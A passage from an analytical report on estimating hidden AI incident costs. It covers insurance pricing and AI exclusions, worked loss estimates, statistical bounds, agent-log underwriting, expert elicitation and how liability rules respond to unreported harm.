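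The average base premium in the 26 schedules was $7,211, typically for $1 million of cover. The expected loss is therefore about 60 times what insurers charged, and nearly all of it comes from extrapolating beyond the cover they sold. Woods and colleagues acknowledge that the one unusual schedule more than doubled the result. They suggest readers could leave that schedule out, or count every loss above $100 million as $100 million.

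They also treated the whole premium as expected loss, which makes the estimates about twice as high as they should be if the true loss ratio is 50%. Customers don't always pay the filed price, since underwriters can often adjust individual factors by up to 25% either way.

The method's main advantage is that it covers incidents with little public cost data. For example, insurers priced business interruption cover at 36% of cyber liability cover, so the researchers put the retailer's expected loss from interruptions at $154,000. The equivalent figures are $64,000 for ransomware and $51,000 for fraudulent transfers. However, all three estimates are fixed fractions of the $428,000, so they share its errors.

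### What premiums leave out

A premium contains no information about losses outside the contract. Companies pay losses below the deductible themselves and often don't report them. When a loss exceeds the limit, the insurer pays only the limit, so it has little reason to estimate how much larger the loss is.

A low limit can therefore hide the risk of very large losses. Suppose losses follow a power law with a minimum of $1 million, and a policy has a $50 million limit and no deductible. If the tail index is 1.24, the expected payout per incident is $3.5 million. If the index is 0.74, the mean loss is infinite, but the expected payout is still only $7.8 million, about twice as much.

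Liability premiums depend only on what the policyholder might have to pay, so they can help estimate the AI actor's costs but not the losses of victims who have no claim.

Insurance data don't cover companies without insurance. These companies may be more careful than those that buy it, or too careless to think about the risk, so we can't assume that their losses are similar.

A common rough estimate is that insurance covers only 1–10% of cyber losses. In NetDiligence's claims data, insurers paid 32% of the total cost of the incidents that reached them. If that share is typical and the rough estimate is right, incidents with an insurance claim account for only 3–31% of all losses. But the 1–10% estimate depends on a figure for total cyber losses, which nobody has measured well. Multiplying insured losses by 10 or 100 to estimate the total would also repeat the mistake of using one reporting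 rate for incidents of every size.

Averaging many insurers' prices improves an estimate only if their errors are independent. A new insurer with no claims of its own may start from a competitor's filing, so the two rate schedules would reflect a single estimate of the risk. Woods and colleagues warn of groupthink among insurers who know each other well, and add that some may deliberately charge too little to attract customers and collect claims data. Base premiums in their sample ranged from $1,196 to $21,084, which suggests that insurers were not simply copying one another and that they disagreed widely about the risk, although some of the policies covered different things.

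### The AI market at the end of 2026

Nobody can yet repeat this exercise for AI, because most AI risk is covered silently, by policies that neither mention AI losses nor exclude them. An insurer that never considered AI when setting its prices charged nothing for it, so its prices contain no information about AI losses. Trout and colleagues find that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent, mainly in cyber, professional liability and general liability policies. They also cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. But in a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

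Insurers have begun to end silent coverage, as they did with cyber risk about 20 years ago. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them.

| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is the cause |
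|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, which includes defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). CSIS also cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests. But approval only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. A lawyer whom Jergler interviewed expects insurers to adopt the exclusion forms soon, although nobody will know how widely until customers renew their policies.

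The scope of the exclusions is also unclear. CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes thousands of defective products. An insurer could argue that each "pass" is a response, while the manufacturer could argue that the system generates nothing. Lyons expects many such disputes.

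The exclusions will also distort the claims record. Customers whose policies exclude AI have less reason to report AI losses to their insurers, so AI claims under ordinary policies could fall in 2027 even if AI causes more harm. An analyst would have to check how many policies excluded AI before interpreting the trend.

Some insurers now sell explicit AI cover. CSIS reports that the insurer CFC added AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and that Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool for screening mortgages. An article from the Institute for Law & AI lists four start-ups in the market: Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs the article's author.

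The limits are still low. According to CSIS, they reach at most $25–50 million per customer, and OpenAI's total cover is reportedly about $300 million. A $50 million policy would have covered about 3% of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Trout and colleagues think businesses could get cover in the billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data and standards, but Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit from that growth.

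If specialty insurers published prices at several limits, researchers could calculate layer probabilities for AI as they did for cyber risk. But these insurers often sell outside the admitted market, where they generally don't have to file their prices.

### What an exclusion signals

An insurer that expects large losses can charge more, as car insurers do for young drivers. Excluding a risk at any price therefore suggests a problem other than large expected losses.

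Gen Re's *Risk you can price, uncertainty you cannot* illustrates the problem with an urn of 20 marbles. If one marble is amber, a policy that pays $1 million when someone draws amber has a fair price of $50,000. If nobody knows the colours, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and there is no obvious fair price. Gen Re puts much of the risk of extreme AI and cyber losses in this second category, including failures of a model that many systems depend on.

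Uncertainty about the size of a risk can prevent a sale even when the true risk is small. Suppose the expected loss is $30,000. A cautious insurer might ask for $300,000 to cover it, while a customer who trusts its own safeguards might offer $20,000. The insurer would then exclude the risk, and an outsider who saw the exclusion might wrongly conclude that the risk was very large.

For ordinary losses, the evidence points mostly to insurers' ignorance. CSIS finds that insurers often can't see which AI models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether the promised controls exist. Munich Re agreed to insure the mortgage tool after evaluating it. The insurer presumably also picked a tool that performed well, but the sale shows that better information can make a risk insurable. The standard forms also don't depend on a customer's own risk, so the same exclusion can apply to a florist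 with a chatbot and to a company whose AI agents move money.

With extreme losses, an insurer may refuse a risk even if it knows the expected loss exactly, because many policyholders could claim at once. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude, for now, losses from failures at the providers of underlying models, but explicitly cover other AI losses.

An exclusion can't be converted into a loss estimate. The price an insurer would charge to remove the exclusion and cover the risk would be more useful.

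### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discusses the company's risks at length. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports the company's warning that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

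These warnings are weak evidence about the size of the risk. Companies list many possible disasters in such filings, partly because investors can sue them for leaving out a risk that later becomes real. Anthropic gave no probability that would help to estimate the chance of extreme losses.

The copyright settlement is better evidence, because the loss has already happened. A federal judge gave it final approval in July 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit*, 2026). According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, the filing shows that insurance did not pay for all of the settlement. Semafor, citing the Financial Times, had earlier reported that part of the money would come from Anthropic's own funds. A database of insurers' payments would therefore understate the largest known AI settlement,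 especially if the policy limits were low.

Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to reimburse someone else's losses without limit. If a customer has to pay damages that an indemnity covers, Anthropic ultimately bears the cost. An analyst who added up losses from both companies' accounts could count the same damages twice, and one who looked only at the customer's insurance claims might miss them.

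CSIS describes the opposite pattern, in which AI vendors cap their liability and leave the remaining risk with the businesses that deploy their models. A vendor can do both in the same contract, for example by giving an unlimited indemnity for copyright claims and capping its liability for everything else. An incident's cost to the vendor then depends on the type of claim as well as the amount of harm.

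### Pricing with little data

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for pricing AI risk. Tufts Now notes that cyber insurers also lacked reliable historical data and faced a risk that kept changing. Even so, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that only about 5% of insurers had loss ratios above 100% between 2015 and 2017. The worst-hit insurers' ratios rarely went far beyond 130%, and those insurers usually recovered within two years.

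Semafor's account is less favourable: cyber risk was hard to price in the 2010s, which led to massive losses. The French survey also shows that a few claims can ruin a year's results. Three fairly normal years are weak evidence about rare, very large losses, as are AI's four years without a disaster.

Nuclear power seems to offer stronger support. In the 1970s, American insurers reportedly expected about one serious incident in 400 reactor-years, while a government study estimated the chance of a core meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down, after American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years in total. The chance of a meltdown by then would have been about 71% at the insurers' rate and 2.5% at the government's.

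One accident is little evidence, however, and the later record supports the insurers' estimate less well. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima produced five major meltdowns in about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one in 4,000. The government's rate was therefore five times too low. The insurers' rate was ten times too high if it covered only meltdowns, but they may have included less severe accidents that would still have led to claims. Insurers also have a financial reason to overestimate the risk.

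The main argument against applying these precedents to AI is that the technology changes too quickly. A reactor keeps much the same design for decades, so an inspection stays relevant. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy, so claims data soon describe outdated agents. CSIS adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

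Insurers can cope with this by selling shorter policies, raising prices at renewal and keeping limits low, which protects them but leaves more of the loss with their customers. Trout and colleagues propose using performance tests as a substitute for claims data, much as cyber insurers use simulated attacks. Tests can measure how often today's agents delete the wrong file, whereas claims data covers last year's agents. But a test result is useful for pricing only if it predicts failures in real use, and insurers would need claims data to check that.

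The speed of change also affects frequency more than severity. A court can value a broken leg in much the same way whether a human driver or an AI system caused it. Woods and colleagues make a similar point about cyber risk, where courts still assign liability and insurers still calculate business interruption from lost revenue. An insurer could therefore estimate the cost of an ordinary AI injury from claims under older types of insurance, and use tests to estimate only how often it happens. This would not work for a defect that affects thousands of customers at once, because neither old injury claims nor tests of one customer's system show how likely such a defect is.

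## Combining the corrections in one worked estimate

An insurer can limit its uncertainty by capping what it pays, but an estimate of the full cost of AI incidents has to include the losses above the cap. The calculation below uses the invented record of 45 incidents from the discussion of reporting probabilities: 18 small incidents at $50,000 each, 18 medium ones at $1 million and nine large ones at $50 million. We treat their combined cost of $469 million as the recorded total for one year.

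### From $469 million to $2.7 billion

Nobody has measured the necessary inputs for AI, so these values are only illustrative.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting probability (small, medium, large) | 4%, 40%, 100% | 2%, 20%, 90% | 1%, 10%, 70% |
| Growth to ultimate loss (small, medium, large) | 1, 1.1, 1.5 | 1, 1.3, 2 | 1, 1.6, 3 |
| Third-party factor | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
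| Annual chance of an extreme event | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Cost of the extreme event | $10 billion | $10 billion | $50 billion |

In the central column, the reporting weights give the same $635 million as before, of which large incidents account for $500 million. The growth factors, which allow for payments still to come, raise the total to $1,162 million. They are highest for large incidents because serious lawsuits take longest.

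The third-party factor adds losses that the AI actors never pay for. In the earlier example of a $10 million injury, the actor bore $9 million of a $12 million cost to society, so the factor would be 1.33. A factor of 1.5 means other people bear another 50 cents for every dollar the actors pay.

Finally, the record contains no disaster, so the analyst adds the expected cost of one. A 1-in-10 chance of a $10 billion event adds $1 billion. The third-party factor doesn't apply here because the $10 billion already includes everyone's losses.

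| Total in millions of dollars | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 469 | 469 | 469 |
| After reporting weights | 518 | 635 | 913 |
| After growth to ultimate loss | 747 | 1,162 | 2,307 |
| After third-party losses | 896 | 1,743 | 5,766 |
| After the extreme event | 996 | 2,743 | 10,766 |

The central estimate is almost six times the recorded total, and the high estimate is about 11 times the low one. All three estimates leave out indirect losses and defence costs.

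### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the final total, in millions of dollars, when one input changes to its low or high value and the others stay at their central values.

| Input that changes | Low-column value | High-column value |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme event | 1,843 | 6,743 |
| Third-party factor | 2,394 | 3,905 |
| Growth of large claims | 2,368 | 3,493 |
| Reporting probability, large incidents | 2,593 | 3,172 |
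| Reporting probability, medium incidents | 2,655 | 2,919 |
| Reporting probability, small incidents | 2,709 | 2,811 |
| Growth of medium claims | 2,716 | 2,784 |

Doubling the number of small incidents from 900 to 1,800 raises the total by only 2.5%, while the assumptions about the extreme event can change it by $4.9 billion. The third-party factor ranks second mainly because of large claims, which make up 86% of the amount it multiplies. Learning the confidential terms of a few large settlements would therefore improve this estimate more than surveying thousands of minor chatbot errors. The survey would be more useful for estimating how many people AI systems harm.

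The $2.7 billion is also an average that no single year would match. With the central inputs, nine years in ten would cost about $1.7 billion and one in ten would cost about $11.7 billion.

The estimate also jumps artificially to the extreme event. A large incident in the central column costs $150 million after the corrections for growth and third-party losses, and the estimate includes nothing between that and $10 billion. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement would fall in this gap. Suppose instead that ten incidents a year cost at least $150 million, with costs following a power law that still produces a loss above $10 billion once a decade. The tail index is then about 1.1, and the total rises to $6.9 billion even with each loss capped at $10 billion, so an estimate that adds only a single extreme event can omit more cost than that event contributes.

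### From three columns to a distribution

The low column combines seven favourable assumptions. If they were independent and each had a 5% chance of being right, the chance that all seven were right would be below one in a billion. A Monte Carlo simulation gives a more sensible range. It draws each input from a distribution, runs the whole calculation and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results is the 90% range. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how FAIR, a framework for cyber risk, uses such simulations to express risk as an expected loss in dollars.

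A simulation adds no evidence about AI. Its results depend on the distributions the analyst chooses and on how the analyst assumes the errors in different inputs are related, which can matter just as much. Suppose an analyst multiplies three factors, each with a 90% range from half to twice its central value. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product could be off by a factor of about 3.3 in either direction. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, that factor rises to about 5.5, and with perfect correlation it rises to 8.

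The errors in the worked estimate are probably correlated. If companies are more secretive than the analyst believes, fewer large incidents reach the record, more of the cost emerges late, and fewer victims learn that they have a claim. All three make the estimate too low. But some errors offset each other. If more victims sue than expected, settlements raise the growth factor but leave less uncompensated loss, so the third-party factor should fall. A simulation that draws each factor independently would miss both effects.

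A Bayesian model can include such links, and it can also combine expert judgement with a small amount of data. Lopez and colleagues show how to do this for the frequency of cyber claims. If an expert expects a claim rate of θ*, the estimate is the rate θ that maximises

log-likelihood of the observed claims − λ(θ − θ*)²

where λ measures how much the analyst trusts the expert. Suppose the expert expects five claims a year per 100 companies, with a standard deviation of two, which makes λ 1,250. If 50 companies have one claim, the observed rate is 2% and the estimate is 4%. If 5,000 companies have 100 claims, the observed rate is the same, but the estimate falls to 2.03% because the data now outweigh the expert.

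Lopez and colleagues also give companies in the same country or sector a shared parameter. In their simulations, companies in a sector one standard deviation worse than average have about 37% higher odds of an attack. A model for AI could use one shared parameter for all companies that rely on the same AI system, and another for secrecy, which would affect both reporting probabilities and late payments. If an insurer revealed that only half of large incidents had become public, the model's estimate of late payments would rise too. This adjustment is only right if the analyst has linked the right inputs. Shared parameters make claims more frequent across a group but don't make every member claim at once, so a defect that stops every customer's system on the same day needs a separate term.

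### When the reporting probabilities are unknown

Even with a million recorded incidents, the Bayesian estimate would still depend on the analyst's prior on reporting, because the analyst can't tell from the record alone how many losses are missing. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes such identification problems from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows. He recommends reporting the whole range of answers that the data and credible assumptions allow.

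For missing costs, the range follows from a simple identity:

P(cost ≤ d) = P(cost ≤ d | known) × P(known) + P(cost ≤ d | unknown) × P(unknown)

We can estimate every term from the data except P(cost ≤ d | unknown), which must lie between 0 and 1. In the database where 3.5% of cyber events had a recorded loss, suppose 80% of those losses were below $1 million. The share of all events that cost less than $1 million could then be anywhere from 2.8% to 99.3%.

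Bounds on a total also require a limit on each missing amount. In the earlier example of 100 settlements, the 82 public ones came to $28 million and 18 were confidential. If each confidential settlement was between zero and $10 million, the total lies between $28 million and $208 million. If confidential settlements were on average at least as large as public ones, the lower bound rises to $34 million. Assuming the two groups have the same average gives a single figure of $34 million, far below the true total of $109 million. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

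An analyst can treat the reporting probabilities the same way. If they are at least 1%, 10% and 70% for small, medium and large incidents, the total after reporting weights lies between $469 million and $913 million, ignoring chance. If the minimum for large incidents is only 10%, the upper bound rises to almost $4.8 billion, and without a minimum there is no upper bound. Econometricians have found the same pattern in survey data. *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024) derives bounds that tighten as the maximum probability of a false answer falls. According to *Changes-in-Changes for Ordered Choice Models with Underreporting* (2024), the bounds are uninformative without any limit on under-reporting.

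The bounds here at least show that knowing the reporting probability for large incidents would narrow the range most. The usual objection is that such ranges are too wide to be useful, as the statistician William Cochran later concluded about a similar worst-case analysis he helped propose in 1954. Manski replies that if the credible range is wide, researchers should accept that they can't draw a stronger conclusion.

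### Pricing AI agents from their logs

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes "trace-economic underwriting" for AI agents, a method intended to price AI losses without any claims data. It sets a price for each combination of customer, task and trace (the log of what the agent did during the task), because the same mistake may be harmless on a test server and ruinous at a bank.

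A program sorts the agent's actions into types such as reading, writing and deleting. It scores each action for how much it affects, how uncertain its outcome is, when it happens and how clearly the log would link it to a loss. It then multiplies the combined score by a measure of irreversibility, which is 0 for reading a file and 1 for permanently deleting one. Averaging the actions, with extra weight on the riskiest, gives a score R for the session, and

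probability of a loss = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6R))

In one example, a coding agent updates a company's live database without a trial run. This step accounts for most of the session's score of 0.29, which corresponds to a 22% chance of a loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is higher, at $12,324, mainly because it includes a loading for the worst 5% of outcomes.

The constants 3 and 6 are default settings that do not come from insurance claims. Changing the 3 to a 4 would reduce the chance of a loss to 9% and the expected loss to about $2,800.

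In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 tasks, this method's average pricing error was $569, compared with $17,700 for charging every customer of a product the same price. However, the simulation generated the traces from the same failure probabilities that determined the losses, so the traces were bound to be informative. The score performed much worse on 5,000 real logs from coding agents, where it was higher for a failed task than for a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

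Reviewers accepted 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not validate the dollar amounts, which they scaled from public incidents. They present their results as a way to compare policies and not as final insurance rates. In the most useful comparison, run on 1,000 real logs, intervening to prevent losses only when the expected saving exceeded the cost reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. Those losses are calculated too, but the comparison depends less on their exact size.

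This approach could eventually supply the worked estimate with an expected loss per task for small and medium incidents, reported or not, but it can't supply the loss from an extreme event. Xu and colleagues limit the method to agents with a defined role and restricted permissions. They separately treat failures shared by all customers, because adding customers doesn't dilute that risk.

### Asking experts

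Where there are neither claims nor logs, researchers can ask experts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, the expected annual loss is

attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists. Nine agreed to estimate how AI would change these factors for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range for each factor, discussed their reasons, and then revised their answers. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts.

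On the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average. But its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and its estimate of the overall increase in risk could be less than a tenth of the human one. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

Murray and colleagues combined the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation that takes all factors from one expert at a time, which preserves the correlation between a pessimist's high estimates. The method handles the tail less well. In two scenarios, current AI seemed to reduce the expected loss, partly because the language model had replaced a wide, skewed range with a narrower one and so removed large losses from the average. The researchers suggest modelling the tail of damage per attack separately and advise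 against using their exact figures for decisions.

Experts can judge a concrete disaster scenario more easily than a bare figure of $10 billion, though the scenario doesn't give a probability. For example, GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a July 2026 report on whether AI could enable a catastrophic attack on the US power grid. Such an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

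*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model that uses its authors' own estimates instead of a panel's. Its central values imply that public access to an AI model like Claude Mythos Preview would add about $67 billion a year in cybercrime losses. Part of the evidence comes from a simulated attack on a company network, in which GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in two of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%.

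The $67 billion is also proportional to the estimate in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) that cybercrime already costs $500 billion a year. The paper's 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so this input alone could put the result anywhere from $13 billion to more than $130 billion. About $200 billion of the $500 billion comes from a British survey that asked businesses for the cost of only their worst incident of the year. Lukosiute and colleagues multiplied that cost by three to cover the other incidents, and they call this factor a subjective judgement. The estimate depends heavily on it. The average affected business reported about 20 attacks, and if each had cost as much as the worst, which is unlikely, this component would exceed $1 trillion.

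A similar chain can start from a safety test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies about 3.2 million queries a year by probabilities of 1%, 1% and 0.1%, and by damages of about $32,000, to get an expected liability of $10,000 a year. If all five factors were three times too low, the result would be 243 times too low. The paper also cites Dobbe, who argues that this kind of risk assessment may not suit AI because failures often arise from interactions between people and software rather than from components failing at random. The paper acknowledges that its calculation is incomplete and recommends combining it with methods that look for such interactions.

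### Checking an estimate

Comparing a total with the size of the economy can expose large errors. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed three models of cybercrime costs that the research organisation RAND published in 2018. The highest total was $22.5 trillion, about 22% of world GDP. It rested on the assumption that every business in a sector lost the same share of revenue as the businesses in a database of unusually costly incidents.

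A more demanding test uses a nearly complete set of losses, such as an insurer's claims file. An analyst would remove every incident that never became public, apply the reporting weights to the rest, and compare the result with the full file. To test the growth factors, the analyst could apply them to the payments known at the end of 2023 and compare the forecast with actual payments up to 2026. Neither test covers victims who never file a claim. To estimate their losses, researchers would need to survey a random sample of people and verify the largest reported losses.

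Analysts should also publish forecasts before the outcomes are known. About nine in ten of their 90% ranges should contain the true value, and a much lower share would suggest that they had underestimated the uncertainty or ignored correlated errors. This test may not be possible for forecasts of how much AI adds to cybercrime. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to detect a gradual increase directly.

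The extreme event is the hardest input to check, because even several years without one are weak evidence. But a tail assumption also predicts how often smaller, more frequent losses occur. The power law with an index of 1.1 implies about 1.2 losses a year above $1 billion, while a power law fitted to the low column implies about one every three and a half years. Five years without a billion-dollar loss would have a 0.2% chance under the first assumption and 25% under the second, so a few years of data could distinguish them if losses of this size become public.

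## What hidden losses do to liability rules

Judges have to decide cases on the evidence available, and companies have to set safety budgets before they know how much harm their AI systems will cause, because neither can wait for years of data on billion-dollar losses. Liability law links these decisions, since a company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to prevent it. When much of the harm stays hidden, the company expects to pay for only part of the harm it causes and has less reason to prevent it.

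### Harm divided by the chance of liability

In a survey of the economics of accident law, Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, takes society's aim to be minimising

cost of precautions + probability of an accident × harm

A company that pays for all the harm it causes minimises the same sum, so it spends the right amount on safety. If it expects to pay for only part of the harm, it counts only that part in the sum and spends too little on safety.

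Let p be the chance that a company that has caused harm has to pay damages. Its expected payment is p × damages, which equals the harm when

damages = harm / p

In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) propose a rule for awards beyond compensation based on this multiplier of 1/p. They argue that courts should ordinarily grant such awards only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

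Suppose an AI system causes $10 million of harm, and the victims have a 25% chance of tracing it to the company and winning. The law compensates only 60% of the harm, because the court considers the rest too speculative. The expected payment is 0.25 × $6 million = $1.5 million. To raise it to $10 million, the court would have to award $40 million, or 6.7 times the compensable amount. A factor of 4 makes up for the cases the victims don't win, and a factor of 1.67 makes up for the harm the law leaves out. Shavell suggests that courts could reduce the second factor by roughly estimating speculative losses instead of excluding them.

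The first factor is harder to estimate, because the court sees only the cases in which somebody caught the company. The court needs the chance of liability for that kind of incident, and an average across all incidents can be badly wrong. In the invented record of 1,000 incidents, 4.5% became public, but the share was 90% for the largest incidents and 2% for the smallest. If every public incident led to liability, the right award for a $50 million incident would be about $56 million, but dividing the harm by the overall 4.5% would give $1.1 billion. For a $50,000 incident, the right award would be $2.5 million, or 50 times the harm.

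American courts would probably strike down a multiplier of 50. Since 2003 the Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. The $40 million award would fit within that limit, but the limit rules out the correction for small, well-hidden harms, which need it most. Judges and juries also consider how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is, an emphasis Polinsky and Shavell criticise. In the Tesla case the jury's total award was 5.7 times Tesla's share of the victims' losses, which would be the right multiplier if Tesla had about an 18% chance of having to pay for such a crash. A fatal crash is hard to hide, but it can be hard to show that the software contributed to it.

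A multiplier can also be too high. If the true chance of liability in the first example is 50%, the $40 million award makes the company's expected payment $20 million, which is twice the harm. The company may then withdraw a useful product.

If p is zero, no multiplier helps. Suppose a hiring model rejects 1,000 applicants, and 300 of them would have been hired without its error, but nobody can tell which 300. Each applicant has a 30% chance of being a victim. Courts traditionally require more than 50%, so the company pays nothing. Shavell describes an alternative, proportional liability, under which the company would pay each applicant 30% of a victim's loss. Its total payment would then match the harm. The court would need an estimate of the overall error rate but wouldn't have to identify individual victims.

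Courts could make wider use of such estimates. Shavell shows that damages equal to the average harm for a type of accident give companies the right incentive, even if they are wrong in each individual case. A table of averages would cost much less than having experts dispute every claim, but it would contain the same errors as the record. In the earlier example of 100 settlements, companies that paid the public average would pay less than a third of the true average.

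### Who has to know the loss distribution

Under strict liability, a company pays whenever it causes harm. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. The company therefore has to estimate the losses under strict liability to decide how much care to take, while under negligence the court has to estimate them to decide how much care to require.

Suppose a company can spend $1 million a year on checks that reduce the annual chance of a $50 million incident from 10% to 5%. The checks prevent $2.5 million of expected harm a year, so they are worth buying. But victims win only half the time and recover 60% of their losses, so the company expects to pay $15 million per incident.

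| Expected annual cost to the company, in millions of dollars | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, company pays the full $50 million | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Strict liability, company expects to pay $15 million | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Negligence, court requires the checks | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Negligence, court does not require the checks | 0 | 1.0 |

With the lower payment, strict liability no longer gives the company a financial reason to buy the checks, because they cost $1 million and save it only $0.75 million. Negligence still does if the court requires the checks, since a company that buys them avoids liability altogether. Under negligence, the company would buy the checks as long as the expected payment was above $10 million, compared with $20 million under strict liability.

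But the court has to know that the checks are worthwhile. If it counts only the $15 million that usually reaches a judgment, the checks appear to cost $1 million and prevent only $0.75 million of harm, so the court will not require them. A court applying a negligence rule therefore has to estimate the hidden part of the loss distribution and how much each precaution changes it. Under strict liability, the court only has to measure the harm in the case before it. The company estimates the rest, using logs and internal test results that the court lacks. But the company will estimate what it expects to pay, so strict liability needs the multiplier to make that amount match the harm.

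Strict liability has two other advantages. It affects precautions that no court can observe, such as how carefully engineers read a worrying test result, and it affects how much a company uses a risky system. Suppose the product above earns $3 million a year before safety costs. With the checks in place, it still causes $2.5 million of expected harm, so society loses $0.5 million a year by keeping it. Under negligence, the careful company keeps $2 million and continues, while under strict liability with full payment, it would stop.

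In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has written several of the main proposals in this area, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. American law already imposes strict liability for both activities because they stay dangerous even when people are careful. Porcaro (2026) makes a similar case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, arguing that nobody can fully remove the risk to digital infrastructure.

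Some of the objections to strict liability are practical. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that it might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The last effect is plausible because a developer that pays for its customers' mistakes has a reason to run the whole service itself. Strict liability also produces more claims, although each is cheaper to decide.

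When a model's provider and the business that deploys it can both prevent an accident, strict liability may also lead both to take too little care. If they split a $50 million loss equally, each saves only $25 million by preventing it. Negligence avoids this problem because a company that fails to take care while the other is careful is liable for the whole $50 million. Under strict liability, a contract between the two could solve the problem if it rewarded each company for the precautions under its control.

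Strict liability seems better suited to harms that are easy to see but hard to explain, such as an injury caused by a model whose workings nobody understands. Negligence is more attractive when most victims never sue but experts agree on a basic precaution, such as testing a backup before giving an agent access to a database.

### When the company can't pay

Both rules assume that the company has enough money to pay for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when it doesn't. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will act as if the harm were $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it can't lose more than it owns.

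Being unable to pay is a different failure from escaping liability, although lawyers long treated the two as one, as Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. Multiplying damages helps only with escape. If the company in the first example has $20 million, an award of $40 million yields an expected payment of $5 million, half the harm, and a larger award would not raise that payment.

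The share of expected harm that a company could pay for depends on the tail index. Take a company with $1 billion in assets whose incidents follow a power law, with a minimum loss of $1 million and a maximum of $1 trillion. It could pay for about 87% of the expected harm if the index is 1.24, but only 15% if the index is 0.74. Both indices come from cyber data, and we can't tell from AI's own record which is closer. So nobody knows whether companies' inability to pay is a minor flaw in AI liability or removes most of its effect.

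In Shavell's model, negligence has an advantage here too, since a company can avoid liability by taking care and will do so even with fairly modest assets. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* shows that this result depends on precautions not costing money. If they do, strict liability can lead to more care than negligence. A company near bankruptcy spends money on safety that it might otherwise have lost to its victims, so the precautions effectively cost it less. This objection matters for AI because safety work mostly costs money.

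Many AI companies face lawsuits before they have made a profit. Tufts Now reports that some have considered setting aside investors' money to cover claims, because they can't buy as much insurance as they want. Such a fund gives victims something to collect, but it doesn't increase the maximum the company can lose.

### Insurance, punitive damages and a shared pool

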